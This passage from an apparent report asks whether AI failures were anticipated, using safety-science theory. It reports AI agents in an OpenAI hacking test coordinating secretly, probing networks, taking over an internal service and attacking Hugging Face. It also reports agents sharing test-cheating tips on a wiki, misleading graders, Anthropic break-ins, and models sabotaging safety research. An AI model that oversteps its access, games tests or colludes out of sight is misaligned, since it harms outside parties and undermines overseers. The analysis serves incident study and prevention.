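| June 27 | A security alert led staff to agents that were communicating and probing the network | On-call staff, who decided the test could continue |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity caused an outage, and staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Security staff, who took the service offline |
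| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | Not applicable |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromised Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on July 16 |
| July 19 | Another security alert led OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI, which traced the attack to its agents the next day |

The people leading the response in early July did not understand how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The communication and the unauthorized internet access therefore did not surprise everyone at the company, although nobody is known to have predicted an attack on another business.

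The first attack on an outsider by AI agents may have come about two months before the one on Hugging Face. In May, the maintainers of RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, stopped accepting new accounts because of what looked like malicious activity. Researchers later attributed the activity to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI was investigating their report in September (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*). The researchers say the agents uploaded about 2,000 packages and tried to steal access keys, while OpenAI says the agents' tasks were benign (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*). Even if the researchers are right, the public could not have treated the attack as a warning about AI agents at the time, because nobody had publicly connected it to them.

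Another group of OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a little-visited German programming wiki to share tips on cheating in tests. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by agents (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took to mean that employees had found out. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it in September, and it has not said when it first knew. If staff knew before July, they had another specific warning.

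*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) could not fully establish what OpenAI had known. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and focused on the agents' behavior. Their investigation covered events up to July 13, six days before OpenAI raised the alarm.

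### Which parts earlier work had named

Reward hacking is the oldest of the known problems. OpenAI points to its research from about a decade earlier, in which an agent in a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Anthropic had found a tendency toward reward hacking in Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it was testing in February 2025. Both companies therefore knew that models cheat on tests. The boat-racing case involved the same fault as the Hugging Face attack but did no harm beyond losing the race.

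After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on 80 exercises that were vulnerable to cheating. In a simplified simulation of the attack, this version carried it out in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's released models did so. This result supports the connection between cheating in training and the attack. Nobody is known to have run such a test before July, so the result is better evidence of what caused the attack than of anyone having foreseen it.

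METR came closest to publicly warning about agents that exceed their instructions. In February and March 2026, it examined the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents using these models "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, which are groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think these deployments could withstand a serious effort to shut them down.

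METR also compiled a list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. In 25 of the 44, the agent both exceeded its task and concealed something about its actions. The list is not a representative sample, because METR chose the cases it found most interesting from its own tests and otherwise depended on what companies reported.

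Of the 24 public incidents on METR's list, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, so Anthropic had documented much of this behavior itself. METR published the list in May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack but after Anthropic's incidents in January and April, so the list can't have served as a warning of those earlier incidents. Anthropic also cites an example in which Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials to show that recklessness was already known. But Anthropic was still training that model in February, so the example can't have served as a warning of the January break-in.

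There were far fewer earlier warnings about coordination between agents. The MIT repository listed multi-agent risks as a risk type by March 2025, but few of its documents discussed them. METR's May report mentioned the risk of "collusion", according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. That warning clearly came before the attack, but perhaps not before the first coordination, because OpenAI's agents left their first known message on May 12. Older research on groups of AI agents may contain earlier and closer warnings.

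ExploitGym's creators had also warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, though OpenAI does not say when they gave this warning. None of the earlier documents reviewed for this report describes the combination behind Anthropic's incidents, in which an exercise could not be solved as set up and there were mixed signs about whether it was real.

Even people who study these risks did not expect the scale of the Hugging Face attack. Cotra had warned in 2021 about AI models that single-mindedly pursue human approval. When she began the investigation, she knew that several models were involved but assumed that a few agents had broken out separately. She lists five things she got wrong, including how many agents there were, how much they communicated and how willing they were to sacrifice their own tasks to help others. She also had not expected them to try so hard to mislead the software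 that graded them.

### Both companies' incidents at the three levels

The table uses the same standards as the comparison of chatbots and coding agents. The January break-in has its own row because it predates most of the relevant documents.

| Incident | Risk domain named earlier | Risk type named earlier | Specific warning | Named by its own developer | Tested for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January | Yes | Yes: AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones | None found | None found | No |
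| Anthropic, April to July (three incidents) | Yes | Yes: the same | Doubtful: earlier reports of reckless agents | In part | No |
| OpenAI, July | Yes | Yes: the same, and multi-agent risks | In public, doubtful (METR, May); inside OpenAI, yes (June 27) | In part | None reported |

All five incidents match at the two coarser levels, because MIT's repository covers the domain of AI system safety and included these risk types before 2026. Coders could disagree about the exact type. A coder who accepted Anthropic's July explanation might classify the company's incidents as "lack of capability or robustness", but that type also appeared in earlier documents.

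Whether these incidents count as anticipated at the specific level depends on how much of the harm a warning must describe. The system cards and METR's list include warnings that an agent might act recklessly or cheat to complete a task. If that is enough, the Hugging Face attack and perhaps the later Anthropic incidents count as anticipated. No public document found from before the incidents includes a warning that an agent under test might break into an outside organization.

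The clearest specific match for the attack is the June 27 alert about agents in the same test that were already communicating and moving through OpenAI's network. It did not mention Hugging Face, but it came two weeks before the attack and gave staff a reason to stop the test. The alert became public only on August 26, when OpenAI published its technical report. Until then, a researcher using public documents would have had to code the attack as doubtful.

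## What set the unforeseen failures apart

Developers often call a failure a surprise, and in the earlier cases that word covers four different situations. In the first, nobody had named that kind of failure. In the second, people had named it, but not for the setting where it happened. In the third, the developer knew of the danger but didn't test for it. In the fourth, someone noticed the problem and the organization carried on.

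| Situation | Examples | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Never named | Cruise's dragging of a pedestrian; magazines flooded with AI-written stories | The idea |
| Named, but not for this setting | Anthropic's break-ins; Gemini's historical images; ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations | A link between a known weakness and new conditions |
| Named, but not tested | GPT-4o's sycophancy; Bing Chat's hostility in long sessions | A test |
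| Tested or noticed, but not acted on | The Hugging Face attack; Grok's sexualized images | A decision to stop or repair |

Cases are in the first row only provisionally, because a longer search could turn up a warning. Some cases belong in more than one row. OpenAI had no release test for GPT-4o's sycophancy, but some employees say colleagues had discussed the problem by name. Uber knew its software couldn't predict jaywalkers, but nobody is known to have warned about the fault that made the software lose track of one. Waymo's November freeway entries fit none of the rows, because the company had reported the fault and tried to repair it.

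Being aware of a danger in general may not help in a new setting. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that chose high-risk patients for extra medical care. It used each patient's past health-care costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Its developers had explicitly worried about bias but didn't see that their measure of illness would produce it.

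### When people notice and carry on

Sociologists studied ignored warnings long before modern AI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Barry Turner argued that people routinely overlook early signs of disaster because of what they believe about hazards. Diane Vaughan described the "normalization of deviance", in which an organization violates a safety norm, suffers no disaster, and gradually starts treating the violation as normal.

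Vaughan developed the concept from the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986. For years, engineers had recorded erosion in the O-rings that sealed the shuttle's booster rockets, and each safe flight made the erosion seem more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that the seals could fail in freezing weather. NASA had once required proof that a launch was safe, but by then anyone urging caution had to prove that it was unsafe. The engineers were overruled, and all seven astronauts died.

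Barkett and colleagues identify four conditions that encourage this drift: pressure to deliver, false confidence from earlier successes, internal divisions that keep information from decision makers, and weak independent oversight. The first two are easy to see in OpenAI's decision to release GPT-4o because trial users liked it, even though some testers were uneasy. The third resembles the confusion over the agents' messages before the Hugging Face attack.

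This comparison can't show how dangerous such drift is. The researchers chose their historical disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show how the process works, "not how often they end in failure". Other organizations have presumably noticed odd behavior and carried on without harm, but an incident database would seldom include those cases.

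They recommend that developers investigate unusual behavior instead of fitting it into an existing risk category. This matters for measuring anticipation. If staff file an agent's strange messages under "reward hacking", the later incident will match a known risk type, but staff may have thought they understood the problem because they had a label for it.

### Known hazards in an untested combination

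Nobody is known to have predicted Cruise's and Anthropic's failures, so they need a different explanation. Perhaps each hazard was familiar, but nobody had considered what would happen when several occurred together.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this idea after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings. The operators had trained for the problems they expected, but not for this combination. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's conclusion: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

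Perrow argued that two properties make such accidents inevitable, or "normal". The first is interactive complexity, meaning parts of a system affect one another in ways nobody can fully predict. The second is tight coupling, meaning trouble spreads before anyone can understand and stop it. Adding backup devices may not help, because each one makes the system more complex.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) write in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the basic argument about complexity "seems obvious and correct". They go further than Perrow in showing that an accident can happen without any part failing. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the legs produced spurious signals, as engineers expected. The software followed its specification, interpreted the signals as a landing, and shut down the engines too early. The designers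 had not accounted for how the legs and the software would interact.

The GPT-4o update fits this pattern because each change had looked beneficial on its own. The Anthropic case fits too, because Anthropic had not tested a task with no available solution in combination with mixed evidence about whether the targets were real.

Leveson and colleagues reject Perrow's conclusion that accidents are normal in certain industries. Perrow put aircraft in the group with the most complexity and the tightest coupling, but commercial flying has a remarkably low accident rate. He put manufacturing in the lowest-risk group, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. He also admitted that he might have inferred an industry's coupling from its accident rate, which would make the theory circular.

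They argue that coupling is usually a choice. Air traffic controllers, for example, work in separate sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. An engineer can also remove a hazard, or install an interlock that prevents a dangerous action whatever the cause.

Kroll and colleagues object more broadly to calling famous disasters unforeseeable. They argue that the hazards behind accidents such as Challenger and Chernobyl were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon". That is compatible with a weaker version of Perrow's argument, because people can know about a hazard without knowing every sequence of events that could lead to it. An unexpected combination of events can explain why a developer lacked the right test, but it is a weaker excuse for lacking a safeguard. Verifying that the test environment had no internet connection, for example, did not require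 Anthropic to predict how a faulty exercise would confuse its model.

### When the system works but the arrangement fails

Some harms arise from how an organization uses AI, even if the software works as intended. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hoffmann (2025) sorted incidents by how the harm came about. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents in the AI Incident Database, then checked them on a random sample of 200.

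| Intentional harm | Unintentional harm |
|---|---|
| Systems designed to cause harm | AI failures, such as errors, malfunctions and bias |
| Misuse of other systems | Failures of human oversight |
| Attacks on AI systems | Integration harm |

AI failures were the most common mechanism and contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents. Integration harm occurs when a working system has damaging side effects where people use it. Starbucks, for instance, introduced software that scheduled employees according to predicted store traffic. It saved the company money but gave workers unpredictable incomes and constantly changing shifts, often at short notice.

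Chicago's police had a similar problem with ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire. In the six years after its introduction, it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers therefore took longer to reach 911 callers and were less likely to make an arrest. Even a perfect test of the system's gunshot recognition would not have revealed this effect.

Human oversight failed in an English test that immigrants took to qualify for British visas. The testing company used voice recognition to find people who had taken the test for someone else, and two employees had to agree before the company declared a result invalid. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings. The reviewers still ruled more than half of those invalid and the rest questionable, and the government canceled visas and began deportations.

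Researchers had documented excessive trust in machines decades earlier, so this was a known hazard in a new setting. Simply checking what share of recordings the software flagged would have shown that either almost everyone was cheating or the software was badly wrong.

Integration and oversight failures are therefore probably not inherently hard to foresee. Starbucks employees could probably have predicted what unstable shifts would do to them, and Hoffmann recommends consulting the people a system will affect before an organization adopts it. The sample can't show how common such harms are, because a database built from news stories probably underrepresents them.

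### Uses nobody had planned for

People can also use a product in ways its developer didn't expect. OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its language model GPT-3 in June 2020. Its researchers had focused on the risk of influence operations, in which a government or political group spreads propaganda. By March 2022, the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes.

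OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives two examples of misuse that had not featured prominently in the company's early risk assessments: spam promoting dubious medical products and roleplaying of racist fantasies. Its first listed author, Miles Brundage, was also the lead author of the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, so OpenAI was surprised despite knowing about the earlier predictions.

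The mistaken emphasis affected OpenAI's safeguards. The company limited the length of GPT-3's output because people had written long, misleading articles in past propaganda campaigns. In a later pilot study, these limits had little effect on violations of OpenAI's policies. The company came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content could be more dangerous than long articles.

Older systems had been vulnerable to similar surprises. Hoffmann describes how antisemitic groups labeled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller". Google's image search matched words and images as designed, but no such product exists, so it had nothing else to show and put the pictures at the top of its results.

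An unplanned use can still cause a known kind of harm. OpenAI distinguished misuse it had not anticipated from misuse it had "anticipated but didn't expect to be so prevalent", and gave no figures for either. Its two examples also fit fraud and toxic content, which other researchers had described as types of risk by 2022.

Later evidence matched the forecasts better. OpenAI disrupted five groups, linked to states including China and Iran, that had been misusing its models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, a forum post about the announcement, notes that people in AI safety had warned of many of these uses, including help with spear phishing. The two episodes suggest that researchers can often predict what criminals and propagandists will try but are worse at predicting which uses will become common.

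### Harms with no one to complain

The gaps in company filings seem to have a different cause. Companies had named social system harms far less often than system failures. Allmendinger and colleagues' explanation is that no single person can hold a company accountable for a harm that falls on everyone.

Two incidents from November 2024 illustrate the difference. Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, which threatened the outlets' revenue and press freedom. Alphabet's filings covered harmful content, but neither the filing before the traffic loss nor the one after it mentioned the type of harm the outlets suffered.

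A company may also fail to detect this kind of harm. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They expect some widely spread harms to be invisible to the provider unless the people affected report them. But someone whose search results gradually become less reliable may have nothing definite to report.

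Even so, a lack of accountability does not explain a lack of foresight. Experts had often warned of socioeconomic harms, but the organizations that could prevent them had little financial reason to repeat the warnings.

### Worse than anything seen before

In several cases, people knew about a behavior but had seen only mild versions of it. Anthropic's break-ins were more severe than anything in its earlier system cards, and the number of agents in the Hugging Face attack surprised even a researcher who studies such risks.

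Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a hazard can become more serious while still being classified the same way. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down in certain conditions. According to Barkett and colleagues, MCAS began as a minor system meant to act only in rare situations. Boeing gradually gave it more authority and made it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor data caused MCAS to push two airliners' noses down repeatedly, and both crashed.

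Severity can also mean the number of victims. Hoffmann notes that image generators have existed since about 2017, but that incidents involving pornographic fakes surged when "nudify" apps and video generators became widely available online. The kind of harm to each victim was familiar, but the fakes had become easier to produce.

Whether an incident seems unexpectedly severe depends on where people get their expectations. An engineer who extrapolates from last year's tests may be shocked by an incident's severity even though someone else has already published a worse scenario. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018), for instance, describes a scenario in which a robot assassinates a finance minister. Severity therefore helps explain why developers were unprepared, but it is weaker evidence that nobody had imagined the harm.

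Risk types hide the problem because they don't distinguish warnings by scale. The same type could cover a warning that an agent might copy one file without permission and a warning that hundreds of agents might attack another company. A useful warning about severity would need a quantity, such as how many systems an agent could reach or how many people a fault could affect.

### A new mechanism: emergent misalignment

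The best candidate for a new mechanism is emergent misalignment, in which training a language model to do one narrow bad thing can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways. Betley and colleagues reported it in February 2025. They produced the behavior in an experiment and it harmed nobody, so it does not count as an incident.

Researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also gave dangerous advice to a user who said they were bored, and it chose leading Nazis when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner.

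Owain Evans, one of the researchers, described the control experiments in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. When the researchers removed the security flaws from the examples, the broad misbehavior disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. So the cause seemed to be the apparent malice of secretly giving someone bad code.

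The effect varied between models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, reports that the most strongly affected of the original models with public weights misbehaved only 6% of the time.

Before publishing, the researchers tested whether colleagues would have predicted the results by mixing them into a long list of plausible outcomes and asking how surprising each would be. Evans, quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), said the colleagues found the real results "highly surprising", especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility toward humans. Evans also knew of no earlier theory that had predicted this kind of generalization.

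Evans called it "a little survey", but its design is unusually good because the participants judged the results without knowing which were real. After the paper became public, some people on Twitter said they had expected the outcome. *On Emergent Misalignment* argues that most of them were misremembering what they had thought. The survey is better evidence than their recollections, which may be distorted by the hindsight bias that Fischhoff demonstrated.

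In a later paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues argue that the effect is an ordinary case of a model applying what it has learned to similar situations. They took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any harmful training, they measured how close each prompt was to the planned training examples in the model's internal representations. They then trained the model and had another language model score its answers for "evilness".

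The closer a prompt was to the training examples, the worse the trained model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of models and training data, the average correlation between a prompt's distance from the training examples and the evilness of the answer was −0.73, where −1 would mean that one always falls as the other rises. In models without the harmful training, it was −0.07. Models trained on bad advice written as computer code also misbehaved much less than models trained on the same advice in ordinary conversation.

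This shows that the effect follows a pattern, but not that anyone would have predicted it in 2025. The researchers already knew that narrow training could cause broad misbehavior, and their method estimates which prompts it will affect most. A developer who had never heard of the effect would have had no reason to score how evil a model's answers to unrelated questions were. The mechanism may have been predictable in principle without anyone foreseeing it.

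More importantly, new mechanisms may not explain actual incidents. According to Evans, Anthropic found a similar effect under more realistic conditions. As a model learned to cheat on coding tasks during training, it developed other bad behavior and tried to sabotage safety research. Evans also says that some models Anthropic used internally and had trained to answer even harmful requests had unintended malicious tendencies.

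These examples are closer to real use, but neither is known to have harmed an outsider. None of the incidents traced to earlier warnings clearly needs a new mechanism to explain it. Emergent misalignment may have contributed to the Hugging Face attack, since rewards for cheating probably encouraged the agents' behavior. But by July 2026 the research on it was public, and developers could test for it.

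### Broad and narrow descriptions

Whether a failure counts as unforeseen depends on how an analyst describes it, which complicates any attempt to explain unforeseen failures. The Mars Polar Lander crash was foreseen in the sense that any spacecraft engineer would have agreed that software might misinterpret a sensor, but apparently nobody on the project had considered that leg movements might look like a landing.

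In the company filings, the share of incidents with no matching disclosure before or after the event falls from 50% to 26% if any AI harm counts as a match. Allmendinger and colleagues defend matching by risk type instead. They argue that a broader match would combine harms that companies treat differently, and that companies can name only a kind of harm in a risk factor, not a future incident.

This choice is sensible for comparing thousands of filings, but it isn't enough to judge whether a particular warning was good enough. Broad descriptions help a company claim credit for its disclosures, while narrow ones help it excuse a failure, because every accident has some detail that nobody mentioned in advance.

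### Whether a warning would have changed a test

A practical standard is to count a warning as specific enough if it would have led a competent developer to add a particular test or safeguard relevant to the failure. The warning doesn't need to include the date, the victim or the exact sequence of events.

*Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* (Katzman, Dillahunt and Green, 2025) provides a basis for this test. It defines anticipation as foresight combined with action, so a team that foresees and prevents a harm has succeeded even though its prediction never comes true. The paper also notes that policies often refer to "reasonably foreseeable" harms without defining the term. To address this, it proposes examining which methods a team used to look for harms and what it did about those it found.

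The table applies the practical test to warnings from the earlier cases.

| Warning | Test or safeguard it suggests | Specific enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: AI may produce "harmful content" | Nothing in particular | No |
| Williams and colleagues: training on users' ratings can produce sycophancy | Measure sycophancy before releasing a model trained this way | Yes |
| OpenAI: rewriting image prompts may change their meaning | Try prompts where added diversity would be wrong | Yes |
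| OWASP: an application may have unnecessary permission to delete records | Restrict the agent's access to live data | Yes |
| NHTSA: consider how a car behaves after a crash | Test behavior after collisions, but not necessarily with a person underneath | Doubtful |

Gemini's historical images were a doubtful match when the standard required the same harm in the same kind of system. They meet this test more clearly, because Google could have copied OpenAI's check for unwanted additions of race and gender even if no one had mentioned German soldiers.

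A warning that passes the test may still not prevent the failure. xAI's rule against pornographic depictions of real people was specific enough to suggest a filter, but Grok still produced sexualized images. An analyst should therefore judge the warning separately from the response, because a company's failure to act could make a specific warning look vague.

Deciding whether a warning about one product should have prompted a test of another can be difficult. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool for this problem. The tool compares a new product with 2,034 past incidents on features such as technology, purpose and users, as well as the wording of their descriptions, and recommends the most relevant incidents. After 21 people tried it, the researchers added 13 features, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups.

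A language model preferred the original tool's recommendations to a generic alternative's in 86.2% of comparisons. This measures how relevant the incidents seemed, not whether developers who saw them prevented any harm. The tool still reflects the useful principle that products using the same technology can face different dangers, and that a product can share a fault with one that failed in an unrelated industry.

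Hindsight can still bias the practical test. Someone who knows about Cruise's crash will readily think of checking for a person under the car, and may imagine that NHTSA's general guidance would have led engineers to do so. In a fairer method, adapted from the emergent misalignment survey, researchers could give the old warning, mixed with others, to engineers who hadn't heard of the incident and ask which tests they would add. If few of them proposed a test that could have caught the failure, the warning was probably too vague to count.
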